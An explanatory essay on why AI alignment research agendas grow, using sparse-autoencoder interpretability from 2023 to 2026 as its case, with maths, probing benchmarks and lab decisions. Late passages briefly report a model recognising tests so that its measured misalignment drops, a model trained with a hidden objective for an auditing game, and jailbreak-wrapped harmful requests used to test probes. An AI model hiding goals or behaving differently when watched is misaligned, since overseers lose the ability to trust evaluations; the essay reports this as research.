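# Why alignment research agendas grow for reasons other than results

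## Agendas, evidence and dictionary learning

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its *Alignment* page that its team works to understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Some alignment researchers change the way a model learns, some test finished models for deception, and some work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings in order to explain its behaviour.

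Most of this work falls into research agendas, which are sets of projects by several people or groups that share a method or an aim. A team that surveys technical safety work every year sorted the twelve months to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* notes allow that the projects in an agenda may also be linked by "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are steered much more than others. The survey team puts Anthropic's work on circuits, the pathways through which a model computes its answers, at the tightly organised end, and "iterative alignment", which is enormous and has no leader, at the other. The team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, so there are new people and new money to place every year.

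No central body decides where alignment researchers work. Laboratories partly decide it by hiring and moving staff. In its April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Its own team had 17 people, so one company's hiring plan could change the whole field's direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the same team had shifted away from its long-running attempt to break models down into understandable parts, and towards work expected to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

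Funders shape agendas through grants, and sometimes by asking for a survey of the field. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review of what to work on next, on behalf of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Mentors choose topics for newcomers. In a fellowship, where newcomers spend some months on a research project under a mentor, the topic may just extend the host team's existing work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such project at Anthropic, which improved a technique for reading a model's internal concepts that the same team had introduced a little earlier. Individual researchers decide whenever they pick a thesis topic or a weekend project, usually with less evidence than a laboratory that can see its own unpublished results.

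### Evidence and the counterfactual test

These people respond partly to evidence. An observation is evidence for enlarging an agenda if it is more likely when the agenda's method works than when it doesn't. If W means "the method works" and O is the observation, the strength of the evidence is the ratio of P(O | W) to P(O | not W). Suppose an outsider gives a method a 20% chance of working. A result that appears 80% of the time when the method works and 10% of the time when it doesn't has a ratio of 8, and should raise that chance to about 67%. If the result would appear 70% of the time even when the method doesn't work, the chance should rise only to about 22%.

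Whether a method works depends on its purpose. A method may be good for finding curious facts about a model but fail to catch a dishonest one. Success is particularly hard to judge in alignment research, because the purpose is often to prevent something that has not happened yet. Anthropic concedes in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". The benchmarks in that project instead count common failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

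A non-evidential driver is a factor that would make a research agenda grow about as much even if its method did not work. The test is whether people would still have joined the agenda if that factor had been present but the method had been broken. The answer is a matter of degree, and nobody can rerun the history of a field to check it. The best substitute is usually to compare the method with a version that looks the same from outside but lacks the part that is supposed to matter.

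Low cost is one simple reason an agenda can grow regardless of its results. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a series of the small networks that researchers use for dictionary learning, each in about twelve hours on one graphics processor. They deliberately impaired some of the networks by fixing a key part at random values, and trained these on the same processor with the same data. A student who picks the topic because she can afford the experiments would have the same reason to pick it if the method found nothing.

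A striking demonstration is harder to classify. Suppose a team shows one component inside a model that responds to legal language and to hardly anything else, and a reader joins the agenda because of it. Whether the component is evidence for the agenda's method depends on how often a method that had missed the model's real structure would still produce such components, and intuition is a poor guide to that. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well an automated procedure could explain the duds' components. The duds scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the properly trained networks, so a readable component is weak evidence that the method has found the model's own concepts. The comparison is limited because the rest of each dud still learned from data and could have picked up some real structure that way. A reader who only wanted a tool for sorting text into recognisable groups could also fairly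 say that the demonstration showed the method can do that.

### Believing a method and working on it

Non-evidential reasons for working on a theory can be rational. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending effort to develop and test it. Nyrup, whose doctoral thesis traces the history of the idea, explains that Laudan was responding to critics who called science irrational because scientists sometimes took up theories with less support than their rivals, or worked on several incompatible theories at once. Given Laudan's distinction, a scientist can reasonably accept the established theory while working on a new one that contradicts it. Scientists have often done this. Many nineteenth-century chemists, for example, built their research on John Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept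 it (Whitt 2023, *Theory Pursuit*).

Laudan's rules were that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems overall and pursue the one that is currently solving new problems fastest. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) raised several criticisms of the second rule, with cognitive science as the test case. The second rule is weak for young research agendas because the rate at which an agenda solves problems depends partly on how many people work on it, so one that grew for reasons other than results will look faster.

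An older approach goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who saw research as a matter of economy, in which scientists should spend their limited money, time and energy where they produce the most knowledge. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) develop this idea by weighing expected gain against expected cost, where the gain depends on how valuable a result would be and how likely it is. If two agendas cost the same, but one has a 10% chance of a result worth 100 units and the other has a 60% chance of a result worth 10, the first has the higher expected gain (10 against 6). A researcher could sensibly work on it while believing that it will probably fail.

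Peirce went further and held that an improbable hypothesis can deserve an early trial if the trial is quick. On that view, the student who chose the quick experiments may have chosen well. Duerr and Fischer mention an even clearer example. Physicists justified the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider partly on the ground that they would learn a great deal whether they found the particle or excluded it. That argument is just as strong if the particle does not exist, so it is non-evidential by the counterfactual test, but it is still a very good reason for the search.

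However, Nyrup notes that Peirce expected diminishing returns, so a hypothesis worth an early trial eventually stops being worth more effort. A first experiment that takes little effort justifies having the first few people work on an agenda, but it is a much weaker reason to add a fiftieth.

Interpretability researchers have argued for pursuing hypotheses in their own field without accepting them. Tom Henighan, writing in Anthropic's 2024 updates, recalled caloric theory, which treated heat as a weightless fluid. The theory was wrong, yet Sadi Carnot used it to derive a principle that engineers still use for heat engines. Henighan thought the superposition hypothesis, on which dictionary learning rests, might well be wrong too, but that using it was still "not a fool's errand".

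### How dictionary learning works

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the model's internal state, or activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304 entries. Most individual entries and neurons don't seem to stand for just one thing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the example of a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

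The superposition hypothesis is an explanation of this. It holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few at a time. Formally, an activation vector **x** with *n* entries is a sum

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j$$

where the **f**ⱼ are the feature directions, *m* is much larger than *n*, and almost all the strengths *a*ⱼ are zero on any given token. More than *n* directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere. If each direction has length one, then reading off feature *i* by projecting **x** onto **f**ᵢ gives *a*ᵢ plus a leftover, the sum of *a*ⱼ(**f**ᵢ·**f**ⱼ) over the other active features. With a handful active, and directions that are nearly perpendicular, the leftover is small. With hundreds active it would swamp the signal. This is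 why sparsity matters so much to the whole approach.

Dictionary learning is the attempt to work backwards: given many activation vectors, find a large set of directions such that each vector is a sum of a few of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It has two steps. The encoder computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

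Here **W**ₑₙ꜀ is a table of learned weights with one row for each dictionary entry, **b**ₑₙ꜀ is a learned offset for each entry, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result **z** has *m* numbers, one per entry, and most of them should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original state:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each column of **W**ᵈᵉ꜀ is one direction in the dictionary, and **b**ᵈᵉ꜀ is a fixed offset that the decoder adds every time. Training adjusts all these weights, over hundreds of millions of tokens, to make the following loss small on average:

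$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real state and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖**z**‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the activations and λ is a number the researcher picks to set how much sparsity counts. The network could make the penalty tiny without changing the rebuilt state by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to match. Anthropic's team first prevented this by holding each column at length one, and from April 2024 by multiplying each activation by the length of its column inside the penalty.

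The choice of λ strongly affects both sparsity and reconstruction error. With a dictionary of 131,072 entries for a one-layer model, Anthropic's researchers found about 100 active entries on a typical token at λ = 2, about 39 at λ = 5 and about 20 at λ = 10. Over the same range, the normalised reconstruction error rose from 0.03 to 0.07 to 0.13. Later designs replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active entries. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

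This toy example illustrates the loss with invented numbers and coloured shapes borrowed from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a model's state has only two entries, with "blue" stored along the direction (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), and that its state is **x** = (3, 4) when the input is a blue square. Let λ = 1 and the decoder offset be zero.

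An SAE with two dictionary entries, one for each direction, could copy the numbers exactly, with zero error and a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. Its total loss would be slightly lower if the encoder subtracted 0.5 from each number, because the penalty would fall by more than the error rose. Shu and colleagues call this systematic underestimate "shrinkage bias". The subtraction also removes small stray values, since 0.2 becomes −0.3 and ReLU sets that to zero. The SAE could also have a third entry whose direction, (0.6, 0.8), points straight at the blue square.

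| What is active on the blue square | Rebuilt state | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" at 3, "square" at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| "blue" at 2.5, "square" at 3.5 | (2.5, 3.5) | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| "blue square" at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The third row wins, although by construction the model has two concepts here, "blue" and "square", and "blue square" combines them. Three colours and three shapes give six basic concepts and nine combinations, and Leask and colleagues point out that the sparsity penalty pushes a large enough SAE towards the nine combinations.

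Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a latent. Its encoder row determines when it is active, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the rebuilt state. Many papers call latents "features", but Sharkey and colleagues note that others avoid the word because it already has several meanings. The caution is sensible, since "blue square" in the toy case is a latent but not one of the model's features. An SAE doesn't name its latents, so people or another language model look at the passages on which a latent is most active and propose a description, such as DNA sequences or flattering praise.

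A linear probe, unlike an SAE, starts with a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher collects labelled examples of it and trains a simple classifier on the model's internal states. The classifier computes **w**·**x** + *b*, where **w** is a learned direction and *b* a learned threshold, and outputs yes if the total is positive. In the toy case, a probe for "square" might have **w** = (0, 1) and *b* = −2. The blue square at (3, 4) scores 2, so the output is yes, and a blue circle at (3, 0) scores −2, so the output is no. The "square" latent in the three-entry SAE is inactive on the blue square, so anyone relying on that latent would miss it. Interpretability researchers have found the same problem in real SAEs and call it feature absorption. For example, a latent for words beginning with "e" might be active on all of them except "elephant".

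Probes take little compute and are long established, so they are the obvious baseline, the simpler method that a new method has to beat. But a probe needs well-chosen labelled data, and it may detect something that merely correlates with the concept. Its main limitation is that it can only detect concepts somebody thought to label. Dictionary learning needs no labels, so it might turn up a concept inside a model that nobody expected, which is most of its appeal to people worried about hidden dangers.

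### No list to check against

A researcher can check a probe by counting its mistakes on held-out labelled examples. Checking a dictionary the same way would require a list of the features the model really uses, and nobody has one. Anthropic's team wrote in 2024 that it lacked a "gold-standard method" for judging a dictionary, and Korznikov and colleagues described the same gap in 2026.

One way round is to invent the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, mixed about 20 of them into each artificial state, trained SAEs on the result and then compared. For each true direction **f**ᵢ they took the closest decoder column **d**ⱼ and measured the cosine of the angle between them,

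$$\max_j \frac{\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{f}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered under a tenth of the true directions in the more realistic version of the test, while still reconstructing the data fairly well. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a larger benchmark built on the same principle, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Such tests can show that a method fails under good conditions. A pass would mean less, since the artificial data obey the superposition hypothesis because somebody wrote them that way.

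It is not clear that a real model has a list of features to find. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Leask and colleagues argue that a proper list would need to be unique, complete, and made of parts that do not break down further. Their SAEs were incomplete, and some of the latents could be broken down further. On uniqueness, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs that differed only in their random starting values shared as few as 30% of their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) qualifies this result somewhat, reporting that the latents that change from run to run matter little individually and reflect structure that does recur.

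Superposition itself is also in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that ordinary design flaws in early networks caused the classic examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, from the same company, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that neurons in language models can be described as they are. If they are right, researchers could have studied the neurons directly instead of learning a dictionary.

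Without a list to check against, researchers have relied on substitutes. One is the training loss, which Anthropic's team called a useful proxy while acknowledging that it was not what they ultimately cared about. They chose λ by asking which value gave the most useful latents for later analysis, though another team could judge this differently. Interfering with the model is a better check. In a preliminary experiment from the same 2024 updates, Jack Lindsey switched off or doubled individual latents in a four-layer model, measured how much its predictions worsened, and compared this with the effect of random disturbances of similar size. The latents had a larger effect than chance would predict. This is evidence in the strict sense because the random disturbances show what to expect from a dictionary that found nothing. It shows that the latents' directions affect the model's output, but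 not whether they are the units the model computes with.

Tests on practical tasks that include a probe or another baseline would be more conclusive. Korznikov and colleagues cite discouraging results from such tests in 2025, more than a year after the October 2023 papers that set off the rush into dictionary learning. Researchers choosing a project in between had readable latents and a falling loss, but no known correct features to check them against. Two well-informed people could disagree about whether the method worked without either being able to show that the other was mistaken, so what they did next depended a good deal on whom they trusted and what experiments they could run.

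## Growth and evidence in dictionary learning, 2023 to 2026

Dictionary learning on language models grew quickly after two papers appeared in the autumn of 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. The idea was slightly older. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on LessWrong, a forum where a lot of alignment research first appears, lists an interim report from 13 December 2022 and a link to the Anthropic paper from 5 October 2023. Comparing the dates of the growth with the dates of the tests shows when newcomers had results to go on and when they mostly had promising examples.

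### How much work

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) provide the best count specific to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They collected 199 records on SAEs and language processing and kept 138 studies after merging duplicates and removing out-of-scope work. They warn against reading the yearly totals as a growth curve, because they searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards and dated each study by its published version. A 2024 preprint that a conference accepted in 2025 counts as 2025, so the real rise probably came some months earlier than in their figures.

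Counts covering all of mechanistic interpretability, not just dictionary learning, also rise. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked topics across 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the number of entries for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a database of academic publications.

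| What the row counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues | – | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 (to 12 October) |
| Mechanistic interpretability papers at five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | – | 13 | 27 | 100 | – |
| All papers at those conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | – |
| Web of Science entries for "mechanistic interpretability" (*Unboxing the Black Box*) | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | – |

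The conferences themselves were growing quickly, but mechanistic interpretability went from about 0.1% of their papers in 2023 to 0.5% in 2025.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge. They used four criteria: how recently a topic appeared, how fast its count was rising, how many of the conferences it had reached, and whether it was still medium-sized. None of these measures whether the topic's methods work. They fixed the thresholds on data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022 and tracked them for the next three years. Of the topics they flagged, 27% at least tripled, against 13.5% of all the topics. Mechanistic interpretability met all four criteria in 2025. This shows that past growth alone is a usable, if weak, guide to further growth, but not that results are irrelevant, since a topic may be rising because its methods work.

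Head counts are rougher. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in Shallow Review's annual survey, which sorted safety work into about 70 agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time workers worked on the agenda in 2025. In April 2024, Anthropic guessed that there were about 50 positions in all of mechanistic interpretability. The two guesses come from different people using different definitions, and the survey team says in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) that it spent only about two hours on each entry.

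Sparse coding was much larger than neighbouring agendas. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers for it, against 11 for lie detectors and 9 for model diffing, the study of what changes inside a model during further training. Some of the 44 report tests in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed poorly, so papers critical of the agenda also add to its size.

### The first results, autumn 2023

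Anthropic's team trained its SAEs on a one-layer transformer. Many of the latents responded to things people could name, such as DNA sequences or legal terminology. Two comparisons in the paper made these examples somewhat stronger evidence.

The first comparison was with the model's own neurons. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the team's rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. The second was with a one-layer transformer with random weights. If an SAE finds equally readable latents in a network that has learned nothing, readable latents are weak evidence of learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) reports that the Anthropic team's automated scores did separate the random network from the trained one.

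By October 2023, there was some real evidence for dictionary learning. In a very small model, SAEs had produced units that were far more readable than the neurons, and this partly depended on the model's training. But nobody had yet shown that the result would hold for a model people used, or that an SAE could do a practical task better than a simpler method.

### Larger models and better reconstruction, 2024

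The labs first tested whether the method would scale. In May 2024 Anthropic published SAEs with up to 34 million latents for its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and briefly let the public talk to a version of the model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI followed in June with a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4. That summer Google DeepMind released hundreds of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, the largest with about a million latents each. In less than a year the method had gone from a one-layer toy model to some of the best models then available, and it still produced latents that people could describe.

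This was a real result, since the method could have failed at scale. It let researchers study more models but did not help answer the main question. DeepMind's interpretability team later counted it among the "basic hurdles" that SAEs had cleared.

Much of the other work in 2024 went into better SAEs. Gated SAEs determine which latents are active separately from how strong they are, which reduces the shrinkage that the usual penalty causes. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. BatchTopK spreads a fixed number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more than a simple one. Lamsiyah and colleagues classed nine of the 18 studies they date to 2024 as mainly about dictionary design or feature methodology, and two as mainly about safety or alignment.

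The designers judged these improvements largely by reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. Commonly, researchers replace the model's internal state with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model then predicts text. This measurement is easy to run and gives a clear ranking, but nobody knew how to infer from a given error how much researchers had learned about the model. A perfect reconstruction from a few readable latents would have been very impressive, but the meaning of a small improvement in an imperfect one was much less clear.

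Tests on practical tasks were scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025) listed only a handful. Among the positive results, Marks and colleagues had used SAE latents to find and remove bias from a classifier, Smith and Brinkmann had found misaligned features in a model trained to predict human preferences, and Karvonen and colleagues had beaten their baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact search patterns used by programmers). Each was a single example, and the baselines varied in quality. Among the negative results, SAE latents had done worse than plain neurons at separating geographic facts, and worse than baselines at making a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

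By December 2024, researchers close to the method were openly asking how well it worked. That month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a NeurIPS workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024). According to its abstract, the talk would assess how well SAEs work and what their biggest problems are.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Several harder tests appeared in early 2025. In January, Heap and colleagues repeated the random-network comparison, which Anthropic had run on a one-layer model fifteen months earlier, on much larger models. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with randomised weights. As a control, they also fed a normal model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent meaning and no description of a latent should work.

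They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent and had to use it to tell which highlighted words really activated the latent. Scores for the control were close to chance. Scores for the randomised networks were fairly low in the smallest models but rose with size, and at 6.9 billion parameters they overlapped with those for the trained model.

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network can give readable latents because text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is absent from most passages, and the network may preserve or even amplify this structure. The SAE would then be recovering facts about the text.

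They also found a difference that the standard score did not show, by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. In trained models this spread increased in deeper layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas, while in randomised models the latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. SAEs on trained models were therefore capturing something learned in training.

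Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, concludes that the experiment mainly exposes the weakness of automated descriptions. That seems the better reading. The experiment still weakened the evidence gathered in 2024, because automated scores had been one of the main reasons for thinking that SAEs on large models had found the models' own concepts.

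### Sparse probing

In February 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far between SAEs and ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. For every example, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's internal states on the last token.

The baselines were five standard classifiers that worked directly on those states. For each SAE probe, the researchers selected the latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those alone. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. The AUC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

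Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the one that does best on the test data will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, the study simulated a practitioner who has several methods available, picks the best on validation data, and only then looks at the test score. It then measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods raised that score.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. This was unsurprising, since an SAE throws away some information and a normal probe does well when data are plentiful. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, skewed the balance between classes to as much as 19 to 1, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs ought to help in these harder conditions, because a short list of meaningful latents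 leaves less room for error.

Another experiment changed the kind of text between training and testing, for example by translating it into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression often generalised better than the SAE probe in these tests. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent that responded to mentions of living rooms. But the eight-latent probe also included irrelevant latents, such as one for the materials of scientific experiments. Dropping the latents that a language model judged irrelevant improved the score on this task and one other, although a third task seemed to need all eight.

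Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted SAEs to win and several times thought they had found a case where they did. When they let SAE probes use every token in a passage, the share of tasks that the SAE won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they built a baseline that could also use every token. They had also hoped that newer SAE designs would do better than older ones, but any improvement was marginal and not statistically significant. This finding undercuts much of the work of 2024, when reconstruction was improving steadily.

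A reader of that post objected that even a perfect SAE might lose this comparison. A concept like "this sentence follows from that one" may not exist inside the model as one feature, or may be a mixture of very many. A probe limited to a few latents can't combine hundreds of weak clues the way an ordinary probe can. The experiment also used a single layer for all tasks, the one where the baselines did best. A respondent accepted the point about layers, but would have been surprised if it made a big difference, and agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants SAEs for discovering features.

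The objection succeeds against the claim that SAEs have failed to find the model's features, but it is a weaker defence of SAEs for practical work, where people care about concepts that the model may not store neatly.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's team ran its own test at about the same time and published the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request is disguised. The team called this a downstream task, meaning one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability.

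The training set mixed harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and others in innocuous instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution test. The test used different collections, as well as jailbreaks and instructions that had not appeared in training, so a probe that had only memorised the style of one jailbreak would do badly on it.

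The team predicted in advance that a sparse probe on a few meaningful latents would cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks than a dense probe. A dense probe uses every number in the internal state, so it can learn accidental patterns, while a sparse probe should pick up only the important concepts.

Contrary to expectation, the dense probe generalized best, with an AUC of 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. A probe on a single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit the training data, although the best latent from an improved SAE came close to the dense probe in some settings. A probe on about 20 SAE latents fitted the training data and handled new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set.

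To test whether its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, the team tuned them further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. It then trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the internal state. These lost less than 0.002 of AUC on the training data, but about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data. So part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information that mattered.

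The dense probe was already almost perfect on this test, so an SAE had no room to improve on it. The team had said beforehand that coming close would count as a success if the method was different enough, but a harder task would have been more informative. The comparison also favoured the dense probe because the team had first used SAE latents to clean the data. One of the most predictive latents responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection turned out to contain questions. Without that cleaning, the dense probe might also have learned to rely on question marks.

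Smith and colleagues were unsure afterwards whether an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data. But their belief in the method had led them to make a prediction, and the fact that this prediction failed is better evidence than another readable latent.

The team based its decision on this experiment and on parallel work that had found poor results for SAEs on probing, unlearning and steering (changing a model's internal state to alter its behaviour). The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, cases where they beat a baseline should have been easier to find. It announced that it would deprioritise basic SAE research but keep SAEs as one of its tools. Garriga-Alonso describes this post as the point at which opinion turned. Lee Sharkey's group had also moved, for theoretical reasons, from breaking down a model's internal states to breaking down its weights.

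*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by Wu and colleagues, who tried to detect 500 concepts in text and to steer a model to write about each one. Four baselines beat the SAE at detection, and asking the model to include the concept beat SAE steering. Arad and colleagues later argued that SAEs steer well if researchers choose the right latents, so some of this deficit may come from the selection of latents.

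Even so, the gap remains. A 2026 benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review tested ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction found by subtracting one average internal state from another scored 84.5, and the same method using SAE latents scored 42.3. The two scores come from different layers of the model, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to the SAE.

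### What SAEs have turned up

Peng and colleagues noticed in June 2025 that the bad results for SAEs came from detection, steering and unlearning, tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept at the start. Good methods already exist for acting on a concept that somebody can name. They attributed the failures in detection to information loss, since an SAE's latents are a lossy version of the model's internal state and a classifier that uses them has less information to use. SAEs succeeded when researchers wanted to find out which concepts were in the model or the data and had no list to start from.

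One example is hypothesis generation. Movva and colleagues trained SAEs on numerical representations of whole texts, looked for latents that predicted some outcome, and had a language model describe them. The outcome could be how many readers a news headline attracted, or the party of a speaker in Congress. The latents included "protests or actions of dissent" in headlines and criticism of inaction by Congress in speeches. Social scientists could treat such descriptions as hypotheses and test them separately, which gives some protection if an SAE produces plausible nonsense.

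Researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study how Claude writes rhyming verse, and found that latents for possible rhymes became active before the model began the line that would end with them. Ferrando and colleagues found latents that distinguish people and places a model knows about from those it doesn't, which is relevant to why models make up facts.

The most direct safety test was an auditing game described in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Two teams could use SAEs. They quickly found latents related to the biases of the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and these latents led them to the objective. A third team had no SAE but could search the training data and sample freely from the model, and it also succeeded.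 The fourth could use the model only through its public interface, and failed.

This is good evidence that SAEs can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, but weaker evidence that an auditor needs them, given what the third team achieved without one. In an unblinded follow-up comparing eight techniques, analysing the data and analysing SAE latents worked best.

Simpler baselines can match SAEs at discovery, as they can at probing. Kantamneni and colleagues at first thought that only an SAE could have revealed certain faults in their datasets. In a collection of human and machine-written texts, for example, an SAE latent showed that the machine-written ones more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same faults by checking which pieces of general text scored highest on an ordinary probe. Even so, Kantamneni and Engels thought the SAE was considerably easier to use, and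 doubted that the probe method would work when the fault was only the second or third strongest clue. The tests of 2025 did not measure the benefit of saving researchers' time.

Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the evidence well, but they drew it after seeing the results, and they illustrate its positive side mainly with two lines of work. The third team's success in the auditing game and the substitute for finding dataset faults both suggest that simpler methods will sometimes compete at discovery too, once somebody builds them.

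### DeepMind's review of its own work

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the team had taken so long to learn this. The team had taken up SAEs hoping for a readable description of any internal state, which would have made much of interpretability easier. Looking back, it felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether this was possible. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring its progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and it called this a significant tactical error.

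The team says it learned far more from proxy tasks, meaning concrete problems that stand in for the ones it will eventually need to solve. The harmful-intent probe and the hidden-objective game were two examples. This admission carries some weight because the team's members had published widely used SAEs and designed several of the improved versions. But they made it in hindsight, while arguing for a different way of working.

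When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal state associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

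### Standard scores and random directions

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues published tests using synthetic data and deliberately impaired SAEs. The details strengthen the case against the standard scores, which could still be defended at the time as a rough guide on the assumption that a low score meant a bad SAE. But they also show that the choice of SAE design matters a great deal.

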